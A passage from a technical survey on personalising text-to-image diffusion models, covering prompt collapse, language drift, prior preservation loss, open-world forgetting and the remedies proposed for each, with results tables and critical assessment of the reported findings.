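Here $s(e)$ measures how much of the trigger's typical vector is present in $e$, and equals 1 when $e$ is that vector. $e_\perp$ is the rest of $e$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. For the key matrix, $o_*$ is the fixed key of the class noun, and for the value matrix it is a learned vector. In training, $\beta$ is 0.75 and $\tau$ is 0.1, so the trigger's typical vector receives $\sigma(2.5)$, or 92%, of $o_*$, while a word with $s=0.5$ receives 8%. When generating a picture, a user can raise $\beta$ to weaken the subject and give the prompt more influence,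 without retraining the model.

When Tewel and colleagues trained the keys instead of locking them, the pictures followed the prompt less well and stayed closer to the poses and appearance in the photographs. In a survey covering 11 subjects, raters ranked pictures from their method, Perfusion, and two others by how well they showed the subject as the prompt described. With 3 as the best possible rank, Perfusion averaged 2.18, Custom Diffusion 2.06 and DreamBooth 1.75. The lead over Custom Diffusion is small but well above the standard error of 0.02. Key locking may not account for all of it, because Perfusion also uses a mask that reduces the influence of the background during training.

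Key locking reduces subject fidelity if training goes on too long, because the learned value starts to take on features of the class. A toy cat locked to "toy" became more toy-like and less like the original. The effect is obvious when the noun is wrong. For example, a pot locked to "shoe" came out with the outline of a shoe.

A second version, global key locking, encodes the prompt again with the class noun in place of the trigger and uses the resulting keys for every word. It produced richer scenes, such as a cat sitting like a person to read a book, but worked less well for unusually shaped objects. Its success with ordinary subjects suggests that part of the damage comes through the keys of other words, as the maps in *AlignIT* indicate.

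### Training only the direction

Kim and colleagues prevent the embedding from growing in the first place. Their method, Directional Textual Inversion, fixes the norm at the average for the vocabulary and trains only the direction $v$. It also pulls $v$ gently towards $\mu$, the direction of the class noun. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) had earlier used related words such as "cat" and "pet" to attract a learned embedding in a similar way. Each training step is

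$$g=\nabla_v L-\kappa\mu\qquad g_\perp=g-(g\cdot v)\,v\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{v-\eta\,g_\perp/\lVert g_\perp\rVert}{\big\lVert v-\eta\,g_\perp/\lVert g_\perp\rVert\big\rVert}$$

The middle formula removes the part of the gradient that would only change the length. The last one takes a step of size $\eta$ and restores the length to one. The constant $\kappa$, normally 0.0001, sets the strength of the pull.

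The table shows results on SDXL and on the larger version of SANA 1.5, which uses the language model Gemma as its text encoder. DINOv2 scores measure likeness, and scores from SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, measure the match with the prompt. CrossInit is a variant of Textual Inversion with a different starting point and an added penalty.

| Method | SDXL: likeness | SDXL: prompt | SANA: likeness | SANA: prompt |
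|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.446 | 0.646 |
| the same, shortened after training | 0.243 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.548 |
| CrossInit | 0.545 | 0.464 | 0.299 | 0.622 |
| Directional Textual Inversion | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.452 | 0.757 |

On SANA, Directional Textual Inversion improved the match with the prompt without reducing likeness to the subject. On SDXL, likeness fell by a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method maintains subject similarity. CrossInit kept nearly all of the likeness on SDXL and still achieved most of the improvement in prompt match. However, when human judges compared three methods, the 96 participants with valid answers chose Directional Textual Inversion most often for both likeness and match with the prompt.

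The loss of likeness may be smaller for people who train adapters. Lee and colleagues' method trains a new token together with a LoRA adapter. When Kim and colleagues replaced the token training in that method with their own, the prompt score rose from 0.456 to 0.635 and likeness fell only from 0.605 to 0.568, probably because the adapter can hold details that the embedding has lost. With the embedding alone, Kim and colleagues' method still fails on subjects with fine detail and on requests to change an attribute, such as a purple version of the subject.

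### Adjusting a trigger after training

Users who already have a trained trigger can correct it when they generate a picture. Test-time embedding adjustment, the method of Bui and colleagues, first rescales the embedding to $\beta$ times the norm of the class noun's embedding and then rotates it part of the way towards that noun:

$$\hat{v}=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\tilde{v}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\tilde{c}$$

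Here $\tilde{v}$ and $\tilde{c}$ are the embeddings of the trigger and the class noun, rescaled to the same length, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that angle by which the trigger is rotated. The defaults are $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1.5$. If the angle were 80 degrees, the trigger would rotate by 16 degrees, giving about $0.91\tilde{v} + 0.28\tilde{c}$. DreamBooth has no newly trained embedding to adjust, so the method encodes the prompt twice, once with the trigger and once with only the class noun, and rotates the vector at every position.

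More rotation makes the image follow the prompt more closely but resemble the subject less. For Textual Inversion, $\alpha=0.2$ raised the CLIP score for the full prompt from 26.5 to 27.5 and lowered likeness from 73.5 to 71.1 (both on a scale of 100). At $\alpha=0.35$, the scores were 28.2 and 63.6, a further gain of 0.7 points in prompt match and a further loss of 7.5 points in likeness.

The results for DreamBooth are less consistent. Over nine subjects, mostly objects and animals, the prompt score rose by an average of 1.87 points and likeness by 4.57. But the average for likeness combines a gain of 17.6 for a cat, whose prompt score did not improve, with a loss of 6.9 for a flower. For ten faces, likeness fell by 2.37 points in the summary of results but by 4.55 in the breakdown by person. With two methods built on FLUX, the prompt score rose by 0.08 to 0.50 points, and likeness rose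 slightly.

### Adding back only the subject

Rotating the whole prompt affects the context as well as the subject. Nguyen and colleagues try to separate the two by measuring what the trigger adds. For each context $p_i$, they subtract the encoded prompt with the class noun $c$ from the one with the trigger:

$$r_i=\tau(p_i,V^*)-\tau(p_i,c)$$

The differences $r_i$ were similar across contexts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. If each $r_i$ is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part that depends on the context, and all have the same length, the shared part makes up about 60% of the squared length. Most of what the trigger adds is then the same in every sentence. The variation is concentrated in a few directions.

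Their method, adaptive subspace projection, starts from the prompt with only the class noun and adds the subject back. One version adds the average difference $r_m$, computed once from 60 to 100 general prompts. The other takes the difference for the actual prompt and keeps only its component along the main directions of variation, two for faces and five for objects:

$$\tau_0(p,c)+r_m\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tau_0(p,c)+P(r)$$

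The text encoder $\tau_0$ is the one from before fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues found that training also shifts prompts that contain the class noun, which makes the fine-tuned encoder a poor reference. Switching to $\tau_0$ raised the average prompt score for objects from 24.24 to 25.76 and lowered likeness from 81.84 to 78.33.

The table compares the remedies on DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using CLIP scores on a scale of 100. "Objects" again means the set of nine that includes a cat and a dog.

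| Method | Faces: prompt | Faces: likeness | Objects: prompt | Objects: likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 24.56 | 61.98 | 21.93 | 85.45 |
| with test-time adjustment | 25.20 | 59.61 | 23.80 | 89.45 |
| with the average difference | 26.35 | 61.16 | 25.76 | 78.33 |
| with the projected difference | 25.44 | 63.40 | 24.47 | 79.63 |

Adding the average difference gave the best match with the prompt on both sets. Likeness fell slightly for faces and by about 7 points for objects. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the 7-point drop overstates the loss, because copied backgrounds, colours and textures had inflated DreamBooth's likeness score.

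Their human ratings partly support this. For a cat, the average difference raised the prompt fidelity rating from 5.00 to 7.50 and lowered the likeness rating only from 9.98 to 9.30. For a plush tortoise, the gain and loss were closer in size, with prompt fidelity rising from 6.10 to 7.23 and likeness falling from 7.63 to 6.76.

When the model already follows the prompt, the remedy can do more harm than good. With Custom Diffusion, the tortoise's rating for prompt fidelity rose only from 8.52 to 8.88, while its rating for likeness fell from 6.98 to 4.51. It makes sense to check for collapse before applying the remedy, for instance by generating a few scenes with the class noun and then the same scenes with the trigger.

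### Norm, direction or attention

The three explanations are compatible, because norm and direction are properties of the embedding, and attention is one way the embedding affects the image. Some experiments reveal more than others about which matters most.

Shortening a finished embedding seems to isolate the effect of its norm, because the direction stays the same. On SDXL, this raised the prompt score considerably but cut the likeness score by more than half. On the larger SANA model, it lowered both scores. *How do Textual Inversion tokens destroy prompts?* (2024), a Hugging Face post, describes a small test with one learned cat toy on Stable Diffusion. For the prompt "A <cat-toy> next to a man with a friend", the model drew cat toys in place of the people. Reducing the embedding's norm from 3.1 to the vocabulary's average of 0.385 barely changed this.

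Collapse also occurs without extreme norms. Bui and colleagues observed it in their prompts, although they describe their default of $\beta=1.5$ as roughly halfway between the norms of the class noun and the trigger, which implies that the trigger's norm is only about twice that of an ordinary word.

Fixing the norm from the start of training is a better test of length's effect than shortening the embedding afterwards, because training finds a direction that works at the original length. When Kim and colleagues fixed the norm on SDXL without the pull towards the class noun, the prompt score was 0.436, against 0.292 for Textual Inversion. Adding the pull raised it to 0.522. Length therefore seems to account for more of the improvement than the pull, although the first comparison also involved a different training algorithm, which affects the scores. With the pull but a norm of 5, the score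 was only 0.373.

The evidence on direction is harder to interpret. Rotating a trigger towards "man" improves the match with the prompt but also weakens the subject, which would make it easier for the guitar to appear whatever had caused the collapse. The pull towards the class noun has the same problem. In the SDXL test it lowered likeness from 0.507 to 0.450, and a pull five times as strong lowered it to 0.278 while raising the prompt score to 0.688. These results show that direction controls the trade-off between subject and prompt, but not that a change of direction caused the collapse.

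Key locking is the most direct test of attention's role, and its benefit suggests that keys cause part of the problem. But the disturbance can begin in the text encoder, before the image network. In the cat-toy test, the trigger's position in the first layer of CLIP's text encoder gave 90.5% of its attention to itself, whereas ordinary words also attended to the start token. Replacing the trigger's embedding with the start token's ended this self-attention and reduced the damage to the prompt. Turning the embedding halfway towards the start token's also removed every trace of the cat toy, so it was hard to reduce the trigger's dominance without losing the subject.

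None of the explanations based on the embedding can explain collapse in DreamBooth's usual form, which keeps both the trigger's embedding and the text encoder fixed. The encoded prompt is then the same before and after training, so any collapse must arise in the image network. Bui and colleagues could measure changes in the encoded text because they used a version that also trains the text encoder. *AttnDreamBooth* describes the opposite fault in DreamBooth, where the trigger is too weakly integrated into the text instead of dominating it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the denoising network, cross-attention and the training process may all contribute to collapse.

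A more general explanation comes from the training captions. *How do Textual Inversion tokens destroy prompts?* points out that Textual Inversion's neutral captions pair the same photographs with both "a photo of a clean {}" and "a photo of a dirty {}", where {} is the trigger word. The loss is therefore lowest when the other words don't affect the picture. A very long embedding, an unusual direction or a key that matches every position could each prevent them from doing so, and a fine-tuned image network could do the same without any change to the embedding.

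If so, captions that accurately describe the differences between the photographs should reduce collapse, because the other words would then help to predict the picture. Kim, Park and Rhee found that detailed captions improved the match with the prompt, but they did not measure the trigger's norm or attention, so it is not known whether better captions prevent the changes that the other remedies try to correct.

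## When the class noun comes to mean the subject

After fine-tuning on photographs captioned "a sks dog", a model should draw that dog when the prompt contains "sks" and other dogs when it does not. Ruiz and colleagues checked this with the prompt "a dog". The original model drew many different dogs, but after plain fine-tuning on photographs of one dog, it drew that dog. They call this language drift, in which the class noun gradually comes to mean the subject and the model forgets how to draw other members of the class.

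Drift happens because every caption that trains "sks" also trains "dog". In the linear layer described earlier, "dog" on its own received half of the change. Ruiz and colleagues report that omitting the class noun or using a wrong one increased language drift and lengthened training, though they give no drift scores for this comparison. The longer training may explain the extra drift, since it gives the weights more time to change.

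### A term from machine translation

The name comes from research on language models. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two translation models, one translating French into English and the other translating that English into German. They then trained both models further solely to improve the German, so nothing required the intermediate sentence to remain good English.

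The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Further training | English in the middle | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| both, with added rewards for fluent English that fits a picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Training both models ruined the English, but most of the improvement in German was possible without changing the English. The German was even better when extra rewards kept the English close to its original form. Drift therefore resulted from an incomplete training goal and was not necessary for doing the task well.

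*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. A model may drop grammar ("is cat?" for "is it a cat?"), change what words mean, or agree to one thing and do another. The dog example is closest to a change of meaning, as when "an old teaching" came to mean "an old man" in a translation system. The paper also describes an existing remedy, which alternates the new training with further training on the original data. Its success depends heavily on the quality and relevance of those data.

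An image model takes the drifting word as input rather than producing it as output. If the text encoder is frozen, the vector for "dog" does not change, but the image network learns to respond to it differently. The term "language drift" has also become looser. Bui and colleagues use it for a model that loses the ability to draw other things, whether or not they belong to the subject's class.

### A subject stuck in its training poses

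Ruiz and colleagues distinguish language drift from reduced diversity, which affects prompts that do contain the trigger word. If all the photographs show the dog sitting and facing the camera, "a sks dog" may keep producing a sitting dog that faces the camera. The researchers often saw the model return to the views in the photographs, especially after long training.

The two faults can occur separately. A model might draw "a sks dog" in only one pose but still draw all kinds of dogs for "a dog". This could happen with Textual Inversion, which doesn't change what the model draws for prompts without the trigger. Another model might show the subject in many poses but draw it for every prompt about a dog.

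### The prior preservation loss

Ruiz and colleagues address both faults by having the model practise on its own earlier output. Before fine-tuning, the base model generates about 1,000 pictures for the prompt "a dog", though they note that fewer can be enough. Training then uses these pictures alongside the photographs of the subject. In the notation for Stable Diffusion, the loss becomes

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y))\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c(y'))\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

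The part before the plus sign is the usual personalisation loss, where $z_t$ is a noisy photograph of the subject and $y$ is "a sks dog". The part after it is the prior preservation loss. Here $z'_{t'}$ is one of the generated dogs with its own noise $\epsilon'$ and noise level $t'$, and $y'$ is "a dog". The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the class pictures count, and Ruiz and colleagues use 1, which gives both parts equal weight. (Imagen predicts the clean picture instead of the noise, but the loss has the same structure.)

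The linear layer shows why this can move the binding onto the trigger word. If the output for "dog" must stay the same while the output for "sks dog" changes, the whole change has to come from "sks". The class pictures add a contrast missing from the photographs alone, because they show the model what "dog" looks like without "sks".

This protection is limited. The added term constrains the model's response to "a dog", and only on noisy versions of pictures that the base model generated. It does not directly affect "a cat" or "a beach". It also does not act on the poses of "a sks dog", so any gain in diversity there must be indirect, for instance because the model can still draw on varied dogs. Even for "a dog", training can leave some error on the class pictures if that reduces the error on the photographs by more.

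### What the loss achieved on Imagen

To measure the effect, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen on 15 subjects with and without the prior preservation loss. They scored drift by generating images of ordinary members of the class and using DINO to compare them with real photographs of the subject. A high score means that images generated for "a dog" resemble the particular dog. They measured diversity by how much images of the same subject, generated from the same prompt, differed from one another.

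| Measure | Without the loss | With the loss | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| similarity of ordinary class members to the subject | 0.664 | 0.493 | lower |
| diversity of pictures of the subject | 0.371 | 0.391 | higher |
| subject fidelity (DINO) | 0.712 | 0.684 | higher |
| subject fidelity (CLIP-I) | 0.828 | 0.815 | higher |
| prompt fidelity (CLIP-T) | 0.306 | 0.308 | higher |

Without the loss, pictures of ordinary class members scored only 0.048 lower for resemblance to the subject than pictures meant to show it, so the class noun had become almost as good a trigger as the trigger word. With the loss, the gap grew to 0.191. This is strong evidence that the class pictures reduce drift, but not that they remove it. Two unrelated dogs also resemble each other to some extent, and Ruiz and colleagues do not report the model's score before fine-tuning.

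The gain in diversity is much smaller. The loss of subject fidelity is also small, well below the DINO gap of about 0.1 that viewers clearly noticed. Some of this loss may only reflect less copying of the photographs' poses and backgrounds, because such copying raises whole-picture scores.

### The cost and quality of the class pictures

Zeng and colleagues object that generating 1,000 class pictures can take longer than the fine-tuning itself, which doubles or triples the total time. The extra time matters less to someone who trains many subjects of one kind. The pictures depend only on the base model and the class prompt, so one set of dog pictures can be reused for every dog.

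Zeng and colleagues also found that the loss can make ordinary members of the class look worse. They trained DreamBooth for 200 steps on each of two cats from the standard test set, then prompted it with "a photo of cat". The cats came out blurrier and less realistic than those from their own method. This may be because the class pictures are generated, so the model learns to reproduce any flaws in them. Zeng and colleagues show only a few example pictures, but the Imagen experiment can't rule the problem out, because its drift score would also fall if ordinary cats became blurry and so looked less like the subject.

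He and colleagues blame the captions of the class pictures. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, pictures generated from the bare prompt "a backpack" helped the model follow prompts early in training, but the results got worse as training continued. They argue that captions as short as "a sks backpack" and "a backpack" do not specify which part of a photograph the trigger refers to, so the model ties the trigger to the whole image.

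Their replacement is a set of 2,000 class pictures with detailed captions. A program builds the captions by combining a background with adjectives for shape, colour and texture, each adjective chosen from a list of 100. A fifth of the pictures show other backpacks in the same settings as the training photographs, whose captions also name those settings. Three fifths use different settings, and the rest use different artistic styles. For animals, the captions describe the body, fur and mood, and the backgrounds include movement, such as "walking in an urban city". Adding the background to the photographs' captions made little difference on its own but helped when combined with the new class pictures.

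This raised the DINO score from 0.682 to 0.704 compared with DreamBooth trained on the same number of class pictures, and left prompt fidelity about the same. In a survey of 20 people, 64.9% of answers favoured the new method for likeness and 52.8% for matching the prompt. However, the prompts for the class pictures included those that He and colleagues later used for testing, which may have helped their method. They also did not measure what the model draws for "a backpack" after training, so the results concern overfitting more than language drift.

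### Training without class pictures

Zeng and colleagues avoid the class pictures by changing the model less. Their two-stage method, described earlier, leaves out the prior preservation loss and limits forgetting by keeping the fine-tuning stage short. On the usual varied prompts, it reached a DINO score of 0.629 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, against 0.540 for DreamBooth. With a simple prompt such as "a photo of <rare> dog", it scored 0.718 and DreamBooth scored 0.690.

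They state that forgetting does not occur with so few updates. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for likeness, because it consists of the cat pictures after 200 steps, and some subjects needed 400. A drift score like the one from the Imagen experiment would have tested the claim directly.

*CAT* (Contrastive Adapter Training, 2024) keeps the original model as a reference during training. Its loss adds the squared difference between the noise predictions of the original and adapted models. The target is therefore the original model's prediction, whereas the prior preservation loss uses the noise added to a generated picture. *CAT* scores the result by comparing pictures made with and without the trigger word. If they look alike, the adapter has lost its knowledge of the class. *CAT* did much better than other adapters on this score, with little difference in likeness to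 the subject or match to the prompt. But a model whose ordinary dogs had become distorted would also score well, as long as they no longer resembled the subject.

A broader objection is that class pictures protect only one class. *Preserve and Personalize* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) proves that a model trained until it matches the fine-tuning data must move away from the broad range of pictures it could draw before, because one particular dog makes up a large share of that data but a tiny share of all pictures. Even with pictures of ordinary dogs added, the data still contains only dogs. The proof assumes that training continues until the match is complete, but users normally stop much earlier, so it shows the direction of the damage but not its size.

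They illustrate the point with a small diffusion model that generates points on a plane in five clusters, then teach it a sixth. Ordinary training disturbed all five old clusters. The prior preservation loss partly preserved the cluster chosen as the class but not the other four.

Their alternative penalises any movement of the weights away from their original values $\theta_0$:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y))\rVert_2^2\right]+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

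The small model preserved all five clusters better with this penalty. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing DreamBooth's prior preservation loss with the penalty raised DINO from 0.603 to 0.639 and CLIP-T from 0.279 to 0.298. Across seven combinations of base model and training method, DINO rose every time, but CLIP-T fell in three. Training took less than half as long in every timed setting, and less than a fifth as long for Custom Diffusion on SDXL, where generating class pictures had taken most of the time.

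These scores come from prompts for the subject, so they do not measure whether "a dog" still produces varied dogs. The linear layer gives a reason to doubt that it does. The smallest weight change that produces the right output for "sks dog" splits the change equally between "sks" and "dog". Keeping "dog" fixed requires a change about 1.4 times as large, so a penalty on size alone favours the solution in which "dog" drifts. A strong penalty would still limit this drift, but it would reduce how much the layer learns of the subject by the same proportion.

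### Keeping the subject within its class

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite problem, moving the trigger phrase away from its class. In *ClassDiffusion*, Huang, Liew and colleagues (2024) noticed that Stable Diffusion could draw a dog wearing headphones, but a model fine-tuned on a particular dog left out the headphones when prompted for the same scene with that dog. They suggest that the model no longer treated the trigger phrase "sks dog" as a kind of dog, and so lost access to what it had learned about dogs.

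To test this, they encoded 70 phrases such as "a happy dog" and ranked them, together with "sks dog", by their distance from plain "dog". Of the 71, "sks dog" was the 26th closest before fine-tuning with Custom Diffusion and the 67th closest after. This is only rough evidence, because the test covered one subject and measured distances on a two-dimensional map of the text vectors, which can distort those distances. Attention to the word "dog" also weakened with more training steps and higher learning rates, which fits the same explanation.

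Their remedy, the semantic preservation loss, keeps the two phrases close:

$$L=L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\big[1-\cos(e_{\text{trigger}},e_{\text{class}})\big]$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual loss, and the two vectors are CLIP's end-token vectors for "a photo of a V* dog" and "a photo of a dog". With this addition, the trigger phrase ranked 36th. *FaceChain SuDe* (2024) has a related aim and treats the subject as a derived class that inherits the attributes of its category.

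On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 20 subjects, *ClassDiffusion* scored as follows against the method it builds on and DreamBooth.

| Method | CLIP-T | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.249 | 0.700 | 0.855 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.286 | 0.693 | 0.837 |
| *ClassDiffusion* | 0.300 | 0.673 | 0.828 |

People who expressed a preference between *ClassDiffusion* and Custom Diffusion chose *ClassDiffusion* 79.1% of the time for matching the prompt, but only 40.0% for likeness. Training settings other than the new loss may account for part of the improvement in prompt matching, since reducing the loss's weight from 1 to 0.01 lowered CLIP-T only from 0.300 to 0.299, still well above Custom Diffusion's score. The loss mattered more in longer runs. With a weight of 0.01, the headphones faded by 750 steps and were gone by 1,500, while a weight of 100 preserved them throughout.

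*ClassDiffusion* does not prevent language drift in the original sense. Its loss acts on the trigger's embedding, whereas the meaning of "a dog" changes because fine-tuning alters the key and value matrices that process every word. Someone who wants both ordinary dogs and a particular dog in headphones would need to combine the method with class pictures or another way of protecting the noun. The method also depends on an informative noun. For a plush bear, a specific noun worked better than "animal", and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method works for people, since "a photo of a human" conveys so little about a face.

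## When unrelated knowledge is damaged

Fine-tuning on photographs of one lamp can change how a model draws cows, streets and vacuum cleaners. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues call this open-world forgetting in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024). They contrast it with closed-world forgetting, where a network has learned a fixed list of classes and researchers can test every one. A text-to-image model has no such list, so researchers can test only a sample of what the model has learned.

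Fine-tuning can damage unrelated knowledge in two ways. Semantic drift changes what a word stands for, so that the model confuses one thing with another. Appearance drift leaves the object recognisable but alters its colours, texture or surroundings. For example, after a model was fine-tuned on a lighthouse, the prompt "photo of a car" still produced a car, but of a different make and in front of a different background. Either kind of drift can also affect concepts close to the learned one, as when training on one dog affects "hound" and "puppy". This is called local drift, and it includes the language drift of the class noun.

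### Using an image model as a classifier

Semantic drift is hard to measure from generated pictures alone, because a model can draw the same word in many acceptable ways. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, offer another approach, which uses the model to label real photographs. "Zero-shot" means that the model needs no extra training for the task. To classify a photograph of a frog, the method works as follows:

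1. Add noise to the photograph.
2. Have the model predict that noise several times, each time with a different class in the prompt ("frog", "cat", "ship").
3. Repeat with other noise samples and noise levels, and average the errors for each class.
4. Choose the class with the smallest average error.

The reasoning is that a correct description helps the model work out what lies under the noise. A low error also means that the model considers the photograph likely under that description. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem turns the errors into approximate probabilities:

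$$p(c_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_i)\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_j)\rVert^2\right)}$$

The error varies widely between noise samples, but the difference in error between two prompts on the same sample is much steadier, so Li and colleagues use the same samples for every class.

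Suppose the average error for the frog photograph is 0.100 with "frog" and 0.102 with "cat". If fine-tuning on a lamp raises the first error by 0.003 and leaves the second unchanged, the model now labels the frog a cat. It has lost knowledge even though the fine-tuning pictures showed neither animal. But if both errors rise by 0.003, the label stays the same. The test therefore detects confusion between classes but can miss a general decline.

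### What five photographs can do

Laria and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on each of ten concepts, using five photographs per concept: a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bike and a car. They used DreamBooth (the version that trains a LoRA adapter) and Custom Diffusion, both with the prior preservation loss and 200 generated class pictures. They then used the fine-tuned models to classify photographs from seven public test sets, five of which appear below. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the ten models, with the drop for the worst-hit class in brackets.

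| Test set | Photographs per class | Base model | DreamBooth | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 50 | 81.60 | 75.92 (32.4) | 79.98 (17.0) |
| Pets | 14 | 86.87 | 82.61 (36.4) | 83.46 (33.6) |
| Flowers | 5 | 50.00 | 46.61 (64.0) | 47.65 (66.0) |
| Food | 5 | 71.09 | 65.48 (56.0) | 65.25 (56.0) |
| Aircraft | 5 | 23.40 | 19.36 (58.0) | 19.44 (58.0) |

Average accuracy fell on all seven sets with both methods. Some of the CIFAR-10 loss may be local drift, because its classes include cats, dogs and cars, which overlap with the ten concepts. The flower and food sets have no such overlap, yet accuracy fell there too. Fine-tuning the whole network instead of an adapter did more damage, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy to 69.86. When Laria and colleagues extended the test to as many as 100 concepts, the averages stayed about the same, so the result does not depend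 on an unlucky choice of ten.

The worst-class figures need more caution. With five photographs per class, one changed answer moves a model's score for that class by 20 points, so a drop of 64 points must be an average over the ten models. If that average uses each model's own worst class, chance inflates it, because the worst of 102 such small classes can show a large drop after even a slight change to the weights. The drop of 32.4 points on CIFAR-10 is based on 50 photographs per class and is stronger evidence that some classes drop far more than the average.

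Another experiment varied the number of class pictures used in DreamBooth's prior preservation loss. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.24% with no class pictures, 76.10% with 50 and 77.12% with 2,000. Pictures of ordinary lamps or lighthouses therefore also help to protect the model's knowledge of other things, but adding more than 50 makes little difference.

### Changes in colour and composition

Laria and colleagues measured appearance drift by generating 1,000 pictures for each of 19 prompts with the base model and with each fine-tuned model. Most of the prompts were for common subjects such as a face, a cow or a forest. To compute their Color Drift Index, they plotted the colour of every pixel on a standard chart of visible colours, which gave each set of pictures a distribution over the chart. The index is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions, roughly the least movement needed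 to turn one into the other.

Even two sets of pictures from the same model differ a little, so the researchers also compared two sets that the base model generated from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise). This control had an average index of 0.11, compared with 0.56 for DreamBooth and 0.52 for Custom Diffusion. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the change. The drift was also uneven, with a DreamBooth index of 1.01 for pedestrians but 0.35 for cars.

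Some of the colour in generated pictures of unrelated things seems to come from the training photographs. Changing the background colour in those photographs changed the colours of the unrelated pictures. For example, a blue cloth behind a toy robot could tint pictures whose prompts mention neither the robot nor the trigger word. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without scores.

Another test compared pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and seed before and after fine-tuning. Across 10,000 prompts written by real users, many pairs differed only in detail, but in others the subject changed completely and no longer matched the prompt. Laria and colleagues found similar patterns with Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and SANA, so the problem is not confined to one model design.

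However, they also found much the same pattern after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. They take this as a sign that any change to the weights causes forgetting. The comparison may also be very sensitive, because a tiny change early in generation can lead to a different picture that fits the prompt just as well. The classification results and the colour index are better evidence of damage, since neither requires the new model to reproduce a particular picture.

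### Concepts close to the subject

To measure local drift, Laria and colleagues used ten near-synonyms of each class noun, such as "canine", "hound" and "pooch" for the dog. The pictures changed more for these words than for the general prompts. In the dog examples, the breeds and viewpoints became much less varied. Both results fit the earlier linear example, where prompts that overlap more with the training captions change more, and the shared start token may pass some of the change to unrelated prompts.

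### Matching the base model's prediction

The remedy that Laria and colleagues propose, drift correction, changes only the target of the prior preservation loss. For a noisy class picture $z'_{t'}$ with the class prompt $y'$, the model has to match the prediction of the base model, with weights $\theta_0$, instead of the noise that was added:

$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z'_{t'},t',c(y'))-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c(y'))\rVert^2$$

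*CAT*, also from 2024, uses a very similar loss.

The change of target matters from the first training step. The fine-tuned model is then still identical to the base model, so the drift correction loss is zero and does not change the weights. The prior preservation loss is not zero, because no model predicts noise perfectly, and it trains the model to fit the 200 generated pictures better than the base model did. This may itself cause some drift, though the experiments do not isolate the effect.

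Used with prior preservation, drift correction raised DreamBooth's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75.92 to 80.98, close to the base model's 81.60. When drift correction replaced prior preservation, accuracy was 80.60. Average accuracy on all seven datasets was within about two points of the base model. Colour drift fell from 0.56 to 0.30, still well above the control's 0.11. Likeness to the subject was almost unchanged (a DINO score of 0.428, against 0.424), and the match with the prompt fell slightly, from 0.790 to 0.780.

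Individual classes still got worse, by as much as 14 points on CIFAR-10, 42 on flowers and 48 on aircraft. The loss uses pictures of only one class, so it does not directly protect any particular flower. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new target, because Laria and colleagues gave drift correction a weight of 10 and prior preservation a weight of 1, and they do not report prior preservation at a weight of 10.

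In a user study, 24 people saw a picture from the base model placed between one from an ordinary fine-tuned model and one from a model with drift correction. They chose the corrected model's picture as more similar to the base model's 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This confirms that people can see the reduction in drift, but the participants did not judge which picture was better or matched the prompt more closely.

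*PureCC* (Liao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) also builds a model's own prediction into the training target, this time for Stable Diffusion 3.5. For the caption "A [V] dog standing on a surfboard", where [V] is the trigger, the target combines the prediction for the same caption without the trigger and the contribution of the trigger phrase. That contribution comes from a separate frozen model that has already learned the dog. Ideally, the trigger then changes the dog without affecting the surfboard.

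To test this, Liao and colleagues compared the new model's picture for the full sentence with the original model's picture for the sentence without the trigger. A score for layout agreement rose from 18.4 with DreamBooth to 69.4, and the loss in prompt fidelity fell from 4.81 points to 0.31. But every test prompt contained the learned concept, so the results do not show whether pictures of cows or streets stay the same. The prediction without the trigger could also drift, because it comes from the model being trained, unlike in drift correction.

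### Limiting how the weights can change

Other methods try to limit damage by restricting the changes that training can make. *SVDiff* (2023) starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, $W=U\,\text{diag}(s)\,V^T$, which describes the matrix as a set of input directions (the columns of $V$), a strength for each ($s$), and matching output directions (the columns of $U$). Training changes only the strengths:

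$$W'=U\,\text{diag}(s+\delta)\,V^T$$

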